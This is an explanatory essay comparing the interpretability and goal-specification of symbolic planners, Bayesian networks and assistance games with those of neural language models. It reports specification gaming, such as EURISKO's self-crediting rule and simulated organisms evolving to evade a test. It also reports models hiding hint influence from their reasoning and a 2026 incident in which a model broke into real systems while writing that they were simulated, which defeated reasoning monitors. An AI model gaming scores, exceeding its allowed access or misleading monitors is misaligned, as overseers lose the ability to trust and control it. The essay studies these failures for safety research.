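Another reply concerns the number of parts. Suppose a neural network needs N unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and a probabilistic program needs only M. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the program is plainly easier to understand, because a reader can vary each of the five numbers and see what happens. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, nobody can read either, even though the program has a thousand times fewer parts. The commenter suggests a weaker title for the post, saying that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too". That version is easier to defend, and the answer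 then depends on how large the older systems would have to be.

Knowing a system's structure helps even when its parts are unlabelled. If researchers took a neural network apart and discovered that it was performing Bayesian inference on a huge, unlabelled graph, they would call this a major advance, because they would know what kind of computation leads from the inputs to the outputs. Someone who builds a Bayesian network knows this from the start, whatever the network's size. But they still have to find out what the nodes correspond to, which is the larger part of the work.

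A commenter in the same discussion gives examples of models that are large and still intelligible: the game engine Unity, which simulates physical objects, Pixar's RenderMan, which simulates light, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. They may be too complex for any one person to understand, but people designed them and know how to improve them. These examples show that size alone does not make a model unreadable, but they are not learned systems. The commenter grants that automatic methods for writing such programs were still at a very early stage in 2022.

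### The argument from size

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, attributes the difficulty of interpreting a language model to the subject it learns. Suppose some other kind of model, trained on all human text, predicted the next word as well as GPT-4 did. People write about everything, real or imagined, so the model would have to represent an understanding of the entire world, whatever it was made of. 1a3orn argues that those representations would be hard to follow, and predicts "with high confidence" that any model that matches transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, will at first be very difficult to interpret.

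The essay also argues that the known alternatives to matrices are worse. Brains are intelligent, but their neurons fire at different times, and measuring the strength of even one connection in living tissue can take a huge amount of work. Anyone with a copy of a neural network can read every weight and repeat every calculation. This is a fair point about brains, but it does not apply to rules or graphs, which are as easy to copy and rerun as matrices.

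Nobody has tested the prediction, because no other kind of model has come close to transformers at this task. For now it rests on an intuition that confuses how much there is to read with how hard each item is to read. A document about a large subject has to be long, but it can still be legible. Nobody could read through all of Cyc's 25 million statements, but an inspector can look up "daughter" to find what Cyc contains about daughters, just as they could in an encyclopaedia.

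It is harder to tell whether a person could look anything up in a learned document. In a 2022 tweet, Yudkowsky complained of 175 billion inscrutable floating-point numbers and doubted that humans could align them. (GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights.) Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked in 2025 what the alternative was supposed to be. His argument, which also appears in the comments on Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), is a dilemma about facts like tyres usually being black.

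Programmers can write facts such as "tyres are black" into the source code, or the system can learn them. If programmers write them, the code becomes enormous, because there are many kinds of tyre, some are not black, muddy ones do not look black, and every other subject is as complicated. If the system learns them, the learning algorithm may be short and clear. But the algorithm that produced GPT-3 was also short and clear, and Yudkowsky counts GPT-3 as inscrutable.

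Replacing the weights with the links of a causal graph would not help, because an entry recording that node 484280985 connects to node 687664334 with weight 0.034 is no more informative than a weight in a neural network. Making the system drastically smaller would not work either. People could perhaps understand 175,000 numbers, but an average adult knows about 20,000 words, so the system would have fewer than nine numbers to store everything it knew about each word.

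The half of the dilemma about written facts is much easier to answer than the half about learned facts, because each of Cyc's statements stays readable on its own. Some learning programs also produce readable results. For example, one learns to recognise handwritten characters by building small models of how people draw them, and these stay readable because its designers chose meaningful building blocks in advance. A commenter on Wentworth's post doubts that anyone could do the same for a model of the whole world, which would have to include the idea that wearing white after Labor Day is gauche and a sense of which mathematical problems the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality might help solve. A great physicist relies on hunches that have no English word, so a graph that captured them would need nodes that nobody could label.

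### What Legg's theorem proves

Wyeth expects that a short algorithm for intelligence is possible but would not stay short. As it learned and modified itself, it would come to look like noise, as fully compressed information does. Full compression is an ideal limit, however, and people open compressed files on their laptops every day, though those files also look like noise. A designer who wanted readability could leave the knowledge uncompressed, so the argument shows that readability takes extra storage and time, possibly a lot.

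Wyeth also relies on a theorem from 2006 by Shane Legg, later a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. The complexity of a predictor p, written K(p), is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. A predictor can learn a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. Legg proved that if p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then

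K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that does not depend on p or n.

The proof constructs a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. Suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and then guesses that the last digit will repeat. A program that runs this predictor and outputs the opposite of each guess produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so the predictor is wrong every time, even though the sequence is very simple. The same construction works against any predictor, and the program is only slightly longer than the predictor it contains. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor, so one that succeeds on every sequence up to complexity n must have a complexity of about n or more.

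The theorem doesn't imply that a system must be complex to predict the actual world, because it covers predictors that succeed on every sequence up to some complexity, including sequences designed to defeat them. Legg also proved that a program that always predicts 0 can learn arbitrarily complex sequences, as long as they end in an unbroken run of zeros.

Another of Legg's results limits the theorem's practical relevance even more. One short, fixed predictor can learn any sequence whose nth digit some program can reach in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. It does this by trying more and more programs, but it would be hopelessly slow. So for any sequence that a real computer could generate, the obstacle to predicting it with a short program is time.

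The theorem is also about program length, and a long program can still be readable. It applies to the length of the predictor before it has seen any data, so it has no direct bearing on what a short learning algorithm contains after training.

Legg also proved that, above some level of complexity, nobody can prove within a given formal system that a particular predictor learns all sequences up to that level. Legg puts this level on the order of 1,000. The result rules out proofs of how powerful a predictor is, but not proofs of other properties, including some that matter for safety.

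### Restricting how a system is built

The best case for a different kind of AI rests on an engineering rule of thumb that it is much easier to make a complex product secure by restricting how people may build it than to secure an arbitrary product afterwards. This case does not require anyone to read everything the system has learned. For example, no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will finish, but if a programming language allows only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, every program in it finishes. This is as certain for a billion lines of code as for ten, without anyone reading them. On this view, the trouble with 175 billion learned numbers is that gradient descent gives them no such guarantee.

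Rules can offer guarantees of this kind. Suppose a bank's system has learned a billion rules full of meaningless invented predicates, and an auditor wants to know whether an applicant's address can affect the decision. A program can follow the links between rules and check whether any chain leads from "address" to "reject". If none does, the address has no effect, whatever the other rules mean. In an ordinary neural network, almost every input connects to every output, so the same check would find a path and tell the auditor nothing useful. But a rule set that performed well might be densely connected too, and even without a path from the address, another input, such as the shops an applicant uses, could act as a proxy for it.

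A more ambitious version divides the system into a world model, a set of values and a procedure for making decisions. The world model can be opaque as long as people can read the other two. The procedure could be very short: for each possible action, it uses the world model to estimate the probability of each outcome, multiplies each probability by the outcome's value, and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. The procedure does not get longer as the world model gains facts, so the argument from size does not apply to it. Language models have no such division, because the same weights hold both their knowledge and whatever they use to make decisions.

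However, a readable procedure may leave out the part that matters. *Limits to legibility* gives the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which searched through possible moves and used a neural network to judge the resulting positions. Anyone can write out the search as a sequence of boards. But the most important part of AlphaGo's reasoning is the judgement that one board is more promising than another. That judgement depends on the network's experience of a huge number of games, and it is extremely difficult to explain how.

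If the values include "human welfare", someone must also find the part of the opaque world model that represents it, which is Wentworth's problem again. Odd beliefs are another danger. If the world model implied that everything the system saw was a simulation, run by people who would reward some bizarre action, a perfectly well-understood procedure would still choose that action. An inspector would therefore have to understand at least the parts of the world model that the values depend on. That is far less than the whole model, which is a substantial gain, but the part that represents "welfare" would be harder to identify than the part that represents "tyre".

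Wyeth thinks that elegance alone does not make a system safe. A language model's training target is simple too, yet the network may end up pursuing something else. Safety depends on whether the designers chose a safe target and whether the system optimises it. A commenter replies that deep understanding can at least rule out particular failures. For instance, an AI that multiplies probabilities by values might give in to a stranger who promises it an astronomical reward, even though the promise is almost certainly false. Designers who understood how the system assigned probabilities could bound them to prevent this. But the commenter adds that a safe system must rule out every failure, and that understanding a system often just means knowing how it will go wrong.

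### Questions that are provably easier for simple models

Some of the disagreement can be studied mathematically. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues asked how much computation it takes to answer questions about a single decision, such as a journal's rejection of a paper, when every input is yes or no. They compared neural networks with linear models, which add up weighted inputs and check the total against a threshold, and with a family of decision diagrams that includes decision trees.

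| Question about the decision | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | efficient | efficient | NP-complete |
| Do these particular facts guarantee it? | efficient | efficient | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | NP-complete | efficient | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Given these facts, how many possible inputs get a yes? | efficient | #P-complete | #P-complete |

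"Efficient" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other entries are classes of problems that, on the usual assumptions, have no efficient solution, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Neural networks do worse than decision diagrams in every row and worse than linear models in all but the last. With a linear model, you can find the smallest change by ranking the inputs by how far each would move the total towards the threshold and changing them in that order. There is no such shortcut once the inputs pass through layers. Barceló and colleagues also proved, under a further assumption, that finding the smallest change is harder for a certain class of networks with 36 layers than for those with six.

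These theorems are the strongest support for the common belief that simple models are easier to interpret. But they concern the worst case, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition is the right one. "Efficient" is also relative to the size of the model, and a readable model may have to be enormous. Suppose a model must determine whether an odd number of 30 switches are on. A neural network can do this with a single layer of 30 units between input and output. A decision tree has to check every switch on every path, so it needs more than a billion (2³⁰) end points.

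The theorems also do not cover rule sets, the form in which ILP returns its results, and for these much of the advantage disappears. Imagine a journal with hundreds of rules, each rejecting any paper that has a certain pair of faults, such as being both too long and badly written. An author whose paper has every fault wants to know the fewest corrections that would get it accepted, and must correct at least one fault in each pair. If each fault is a point and each rule is a line between two points, this is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues used the same problem to prove that finding the fewest changes that would alter a decision is hard for neural networks. The author can understand each of the journal's rules and still be unable to work out what they jointly require.

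### Whether transparency helps people catch mistakes

None of the trials with ILP asked people to notice an error. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that did, with 3,800 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a linear model. Some saw how the model worked and others saw only its output. In the simplest version, the price was $350,000 for each bathroom plus $1,000 for each square foot, minus $260,000. Another version used eight features. Every version showed the same predictions, so only the presentation could affect participants' answers.

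Among the test cases was an invented flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The simple formula gives it a price of about $1.5 million, of which $700,000 is for the two extra bathrooms. A sensible participant would go well below that. The table shows how seeing the formula affected people's corrections for this flat:

| Experiment | People | Conditions | Effect of seeing the formula |
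|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | smaller corrections (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | smaller corrections (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimate before seeing the model | no clear effect (p = 0.847) |
| 4 | 397 | No warning | smaller corrections (p < 0.001) |
| 4 | 403 | Warning that the flat was unusual | no clear effect (p = 0.996) |

People who saw the two-feature formula understood the model well enough to predict its prices better (p < 0.001 in both experiments that tested this), but they corrected its error less. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula took up attention that people would otherwise have given to the flat. In the first two experiments, participants also had to guess the model's price before giving their own, so those who guessed it well may have stayed close to a figure that was too high. The remedies that worked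 fit the attention explanation, because both the warning and the initial estimate made people look at the flat. For a less peculiar flat with two bathrooms, seeing the formula did not significantly change how far people moved away from the model's price.

The participants were members of the public working with one kind of model on one task, and specialists might do better. Transparency did help the researchers in a small way. To find a flat that the model would get wrong, they looked at its formula, saw that it put an unreasonably high value on extra bathrooms, and invented a flat with three bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. An inspector who checks a model before anyone uses it, like the researchers, has time to work out what each number implies, while the participants were more like a doctor or loan officer handling one case after another.

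Even the inspector has more trouble with eight features than with two. The eight-feature formula subtracted money for each additional room because the number of rooms overlaps with the number of bedrooms, and a reader could easily take this for a mistake. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were worse at predicting the model's output than any other group, including those who saw no weights.

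## Writing a goal into a system

The formula for New York flats only predicted prices, and people decided what to do with the predictions. A system that makes the decisions itself also needs a goal. In several of the older designs, the goal is a separate formula or table that a person writes, so the premise that designers can write a goal in directly is true of those designs. It is harder to write a goal that leads to the behaviour the designers wanted.

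### Goal conditions and utility nodes

A planner is a program that works out a sequence of actions. As Weld (1994) explains in *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning*, its inputs are descriptions of the world, the goal and the possible actions, all written in a formal language. A program that looks after a computer's disk might have the goal "disk use is below 90%". Any plan that makes this condition true counts as a success, and a basic planner does not rank successful plans.

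A condition is either true or false, which is awkward when success comes in degrees or outcomes are uncertain. A decision graph deals with this by adding two kinds of node to a Bayesian network. The system chooses the value of a decision node, and a utility node has a table that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The system then picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over every outcome o

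Suppose a controller must decide whether to run a garden sprinkler overnight, and the probability of rain is 0.2. The utility table gives 10 points for a wet lawn in the morning and subtracts 3 for the water the sprinkler uses. If the sprinkler runs, the lawn will certainly be wet, so the expected utility is 10 − 3 = 7. If it stays off, the expected utility is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. The table shows what happens when one number changes:

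| Change | Sprinkler on | Sprinkler off | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 | on |
| Probability of rain rises to 0.8 | 7 | 8 | off |
| Cost of water rises to 9 | 1 | 2 | off |

The first change is to a belief and the second is to the goal, and neither affects the other. This separation is the main advantage of an explicit goal, because someone who disagrees with a decision can tell whether to correct the forecast or the preference. That would be hard in a neural network trained on the owner's past decisions. The owner can also work out in advance that, at the original cost of water, the sprinkler will run whenever the probability of rain is below 0.7.

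However, the controller uses only the information in the table, so it will turn on the sprinkler even if a guest is asleep on the lawn.

### "Do no harm" as a constraint on plans

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to make planners avoid harmful side effects. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In one of their examples, a robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy road. In another, a program gets disk use below 90% by deleting irreplaceable documents.

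Their first tool is a constraint called dont-disturb. Let W₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and Wⱼ the state after its jth action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, at every step j and for every way θ of filling in the variables in C:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

To protect documents, C could be "f is on backup tape or f is a file". Any file that exists at the start must then remain unless it is backed up on tape. The agent only has to avoid causing new violations. If a rule requires all of a user's files to be private and one is already public, the agent may leave it public. These constraints can therefore never contradict each other, because a plan that does nothing satisfies them all.

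Before the planner adds an action, it checks the action's effects against each constraint. If it finds a possible violation, it has four options:

- **Disavow:** if the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage and the planner can add it.
- **Confront:** if the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner can make that condition false first. For example, emptying a recycle bin deletes only the files in it, so the planner can move a file out beforehand.
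- **Evade:** the planner can satisfy the constraint in another way, such as by copying the document to tape.
- **Refuse:** the planner can reject the action and look for another.

The command to delete a paper from the disk leaves only the last two options, because the paper exists and the command deletes it unconditionally. If the planner cannot find a safe plan, it must disobey the order. Each check is quick, taking time proportional to the number of effects times the length of the constraint, although the planner may have to search longer for an acceptable plan.

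A weaker constraint, restore, requires only that a condition be true again when the plan ends. An agent may decompress a file to search it, but must compress it again afterwards. Orders take priority over restore, so the agent may leave the file uncompressed if it cannot otherwise do what the user asked. The planner first finds a way to achieve the goal and then adds steps to clean up. It can therefore choose a method with permanent side effects even when another method would have none, and ruling this out could require searching every possible plan.

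Weld and Etzioni showed how a planner can respect a list of prohibitions, but they did not define harm. Somebody still has to think of protecting the documents or keeping the road clear. Their method also assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about the initial state, that its actions have predictable effects and that nothing else changes the world. They list several other gaps:

- **Resources.** An omelette requires some broken eggs, but to find the plan that breaks the fewest, an agent may have to examine them all.
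- **Inaction.** An agent that tries to prevent every harm might spend all its time looking for danger, or tidy up while its user is still working.
- **Trade-offs.** The strict order of priorities means that one protected file outweighs any order, however urgent.

A utility function can express trade-offs, but Weld and Etzioni avoided using one because the agent would have to look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one.

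### Principles learned from ethicists' judgments

Designers can also learn a goal from examples. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe a program that uses ILP to turn ethicists' judgments of particular cases into a general principle. In one set of cases, a driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something, and the car must decide whether to take control. An ethicist names the features that matter and rates both actions on each of them. GenEth then subtracts the ratings of the worse action from those of the better one. For a driver who keeps weaving out of the lane with nothing ahead, the ethicist prefers that the car take control:

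| | Avoiding collision | Staying in lane | Driver's autonomy | Speed limit | Preventing imminent harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take control | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the driver in control | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

GenEth starts with a principle that accepts every comparison, including those with the preference reversed. It then raises the minimum differences in ratings that the principle requires until all the reversed comparisons are rejected, and adds another clause whenever this excludes a correct comparison. If two cases have the same ratings but opposite verdicts, the ethicist must add a feature or use a wider scale.

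From six driving cases, GenEth learned that action A is preferable to action B if at least one of these statements is true:

1. A is better at staying in the lane.
2. A is better at avoiding a collision.
3. A is better at preventing imminent harm.
4. A is better at keeping to the speed limit and at most one point worse at preventing harm.
5. A is at most one point worse on each of four features: lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm.

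An engineer can trace each clause to the cases behind it, which is harder with the similarity weights in a case-based system, and can also find mistakes. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the car could take control and steer back. The first clause ranks taking control higher because it is better at staying in the lane, while the third ranks leaving the driver in control higher because it is better at preventing harm. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other, which makes them equally good in GenEth's scheme. None of the six training cases set staying in the lane against preventing harm, so training didn't correct this. Adding such a case could fix the mistake, but someone would first have to notice the gap.

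Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth on 28 questions about driving, medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, and search and rescue. Five ethicists gave 140 answers, of which 123 (88%) matched GenEth's, and the majority agreed with it on every question. However, one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with GenEth every time. The other four matched it in 95 of 112 answers (85%). In addition, 60% of the questions were training cases, including six of the eight driving questions. The test shows that other ethicists largely shared the judgments GenEth learned from, but it is weak evidence that GenEth's principles work in new situations.

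Having few training cases is less of a problem for ILP than for most methods. In an earlier medical system with three duties and 18 possible cases, four training cases were enough to produce a principle that covered the rest. In GenEth, the ethicist supplies the ratings, such as how much harm a bale of hay ahead might cause, but a car on the road would still need some way to work them out.

### Three failures that an explicit goal does not prevent

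A goal may **omit something that matters**, as in the pothole example. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many such cases from evolutionary search, which repeatedly copies the best-scoring designs with random changes. In one case, the search produced an optical system that met every formal requirement and was twice as good as the best designs from another method, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick because nobody had thought to set a maximum.

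The terms of a goal may also be **wrongly grounded**. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post from a group that works on rescue robots, describes a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed Asimov's First Law because it avoided people. The robot actually avoided heat sources, and it avoided people only because they are warm. A constraint such as "never touch a person" would be readable in that robot's code, but it would not protect someone whose clothing kept in their body heat.

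Finally, a system may **satisfy the goal in an unintended way**. The best-known early example is EURISKO, a program that Doug Lenat built before starting Cyc. It used rules of thumb to make discoveries and invent new rules, and gave each rule a "worth" of up to 1,000 based on how useful it had been. Lenat's account in *EURISKO* (1983) describes an invented rule, H59, that quickly reached 999. Whenever the program produced a valuable conjecture, H59 listed itself as one of the discoverers, so it shared the credit without having contributed.

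Although H59 was an explicit rule in a symbolic program, the researchers could not at first tell from reading it why it scored so well, and had to watch it run. Such tricks were also hard to prevent, because the rules could change any part of EURISKO's code, including any safeguards Lenat added. He eventually put a small part of the program where the rules could not modify it.

EURISKO also designed fleets for a war game with more than 100 pages of rules, and won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Under those rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat wanted to win the game and was happy with such loopholes. If he had wanted to learn how to design real warships, the same fleet would have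 been a failure, even with the same rules and score.

Rewriting the goal does not always help. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Peter Krcah used evolutionary search to produce simulated creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the results were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7, but some were tall towers that never moved. To close this loophole, Krcah changed the score to the height gained by the block that started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better, again without jumping. They were long, top-heavy poles that toppled over so that the foot swung into the air. Both scores were simple enough for anyone to understand.

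These examples cannot show how often such failures happen, because Lehman and colleagues chose the best 32 of 90 submissions. However, they think the most common way evolutionary search surprises researchers is probably a mismatch between the score and what the researchers intended.

### Why stronger search can make an explicit goal more dangerous

Some people conclude that a capable planner with an explicit utility function would be harder to align than other systems. Much early writing on AI risk had this kind of system in mind, and its pessimism came partly from the difficulty of stating human values without leaving a loophole. Suppose the disk program's utility is the amount of space it frees:

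| Plan | Space freed | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | 5 GB | nothing |
| Compress old logs | 12 GB | a little time |
| Delete the family photographs | 200 GB | the photographs |

A weak planner that finds only the first two plans will compress the logs. A stronger one that finds all three will delete the photographs. Both use the same utility function, so the better search makes the result worse. As the number of possible plans grows, the highest-scoring one becomes more likely to sacrifice something the designers left out of the function. Chess programs such as Deep Blue avoid this problem because the rules of chess are complete, but few other tasks have such complete rules.

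The argument is sound, but it applies to any strong search for a high score, whether or not the system it produces has an explicit goal. Lehman and colleagues also describe a neural network that learned to play the video game Q\*bert through evolutionary search. It exploited a previously unknown bug and raised the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. A network that only reacts to the screen may at least reveal such tricks during training. A planner works out new actions for each situation, so it may not exploit a loophole until people already rely on it. The planner also lacks the background knowledge that a language model can draw on when someone asks it in ordinary English to free some space.

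Designers can reduce the pressure by using a goal condition instead of a utility function. A planner that only has to get disk use below 90% gains nothing by freeing 200 GB if 5 GB is enough. However, Weld and Etzioni's program deleted irreplaceable documents to meet this same condition, because it accepted any plan that met the goal.

An explicit goal is also easier to correct once someone has seen it fail. A program-repair system that was given faulty sorting code to fix made the code return an empty list. This passed the test, which checked only whether the output was in order. The researchers could then add the missing requirement that the output contain the same items as the input.

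This works only if tests reveal the problem. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so his program tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that reproduced faster than their parents. The population evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. Ofria then made the test look like the normal environment, but organisms evolved to use their faster method only some of the time, so many still passed. He solved the problem by monitoring them in the normal environment.

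### Designs that stay uncertain about the goal

Another response is to avoid giving the system a fixed goal. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a utility function that only the person knows. The machine starts with a set of candidate goals and a probability for each. The robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, updates these probabilities after every action the person takes.

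Suppose the disk program believes that there is a 20% chance that its user wants to keep the photographs. Deleting them is worth 10 points if they are unwanted and costs 100 if they are wanted. Asking costs 1 point, and the program will then do as the user says:

| Action | Photographs unwanted | Photographs wanted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 10 | −100 | −12 |
| Leave them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
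| Ask first | 9 | −1 | 7 |

A program certain that the photographs were unwanted would delete them, since 10 is more than 9. The uncertain program asks first, even though nobody gave it a separate rule about asking permission. It would delete the photographs without asking only if it were more than 99% sure they were unwanted.

The program can also learn from what the user does. Suppose it assumes that people open the photograph folder on 50% of days if they want the photographs and on 5% of days if they do not. If the user opens the folder today, the probability that the user wants the photographs rises from 0.2 to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.04), or about 0.71. But this depends on the assumption about how people behave. If this user opens folders mainly to check them before deleting them, the probability should have fallen instead.

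Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on very small problems. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied them to building houses in a version of Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The assistant cannot see the plan of the house. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a planner uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

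Working with a simulated person, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced them only to 241. Real participants rated the first assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were especially impressed that the first assistant removed the remaining wrong blocks after they had removed one or two. This is good evidence that making an assistant uncertain about the goal can be practical on a fairly large task.

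The result also depended on a realistic model of people. Laidlaw and colleagues found that models that assumed people pursue their goals almost perfectly predicted real players' actions poorly. The best assistants came from models that combined planning with imitation of five recorded players. The goal was always an arrangement of blocks, which is much simpler than most of what people care about.

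Learning in assistance games also has theoretical limits. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with many rounds, in which the person's preference can change between rounds and the assistant sees only the person's action before it responds. Even with only 10 possible preferences and 10 actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ possible pairs of strategies. The paper gives efficient learning methods whose average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would earn. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption about which problems are computationally hard. The guarantee requires the person, like the assistant, to follow a prescribed learning method, and the assistant to find out the true reward after each round,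 neither of which is realistic for most uses.

Designers can still omit something important, because they have to choose the candidate goals. If every candidate for the disk program concerns only storage and speed, the program cannot learn that photographs matter, however long it watches the user. Designers no longer have to know in advance how much the user values the photographs, but they still have to include candidate goals that give the photographs some value.

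## What today's neural networks offer on the same two counts

Developers of language models do not have to list candidate goals. They train a network on text that covers photographs, privacy and most other things people care about, then train it further to act in line with those concerns. The model can then take account of things that nobody listed. But it contains no formula that specifies its goals, so developers have to infer them from its behaviour, its writing or the numbers inside it.

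### Features and traced computations

A single unit in a language model usually has no single meaning. It may respond to French text, legal citations and recipes, and one idea may involve many units. Researchers therefore look for patterns across units. At any point in the calculation, the activity of the units is a long list of numbers, a. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild this list from a large stock of fixed patterns:

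a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern, and the f in front of it is that pattern's strength in the current text. Training penalises the second network for using many patterns at once, so nearly all the f values are zero for any given text. Researchers call the patterns features. To name a feature, they read the passages where it is strongest, and if these all concern Texas, they label it "Texas". Wentworth said that an unlabelled graph would require the same work, and the label can be wrong in the same ways.

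A label is more trustworthy if it predicts what happens when someone changes the feature. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They replaced part of the network with an approximation made of features and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones. Features for Dallas contributed to features for Texas, which contributed, along with features for capital cities, to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step.

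The method gave the researchers a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each account covered only part of the calculation for a single prompt, whereas an ILP program's derivation of an answer contains every step. The researchers also chose which prompts to study, so a quarter of those prompts is not the same as a quarter of what the model does, which nobody knows how to measure.

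Two leading teams have since moved away from full understanding as their main aim. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more directly practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team once aimed to break whole networks down into understandable parts. It now prioritizes research likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

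### Reading what a model writes before it acts

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. Reading this text is much easier than analysing features, but it may leave out whatever determined the answer. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When the hint had changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only about 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's about 39% of the time.

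Those models are old, but newer ones may be harder to monitor in this way. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Investigators relied heavily on written reasoning after a series of incidents in 2026. Anthropic's September assessment covers four cases in which its models broke into outside computer systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that everything it reached was part of a simulation. In its first report, in July, Anthropic largely accepted this and attributed the attack to a mistaken belief, but it withdrew that explanation in the September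 assessment.

To check the model's reasoning, the researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding history. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence of real systems after only three actions, about 1% of the total. After 72% of actions it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and after the rest it did not address the question. Anyone could read the reasoning, but the researchers needed this comparison to see how biased it was. A program that monitors written reasoning for reckless behaviour would have missed the incident, because the model had argued convincingly that no real systems were at risk.

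Anthropic also used a tool that turns the activity inside the model into a paragraph of English. For 234 of its actions, the model described its surroundings as simulated, but for 44 of these (19%) the tool's paragraph indicated that the surroundings were real. If the tool were reliable, it would have revealed a doubt that the written reasoning left out. But the tool sometimes invents content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Its researchers still put most trust in the written reasoning and in the model's answers to questions. In a Bayesian network with a node for "this system is simulated", an inspector could have looked up the probability.

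### Networks built to be easier to read

Developers can also make a network more readable from the start. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each unit connected to only a few others. They looked for the smallest part of the network that could do a simple task, such as closing quoted text in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well, and the researchers could draw some of them as a diagram and check each connection. However, such a network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of the same ability.

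Another design makes the network predict named concepts first and base its answer only on them. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested it in 2020 on photographs of birds, using 112 labelled traits such as wing colour. Their concept-based networks misidentified between 20% and 24% of the birds, compared with about 18% for an ordinary network. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, they were no less accurate than an ordinary network. A user who notices a wrong trait can correct it, and the answer changes accordingly. But the design needs concept labels, as the best remedies for reasoning shortcuts did, and it is hard to imagine supplying them for a model that must handle everything people write about.

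### How a written constitution shapes a model

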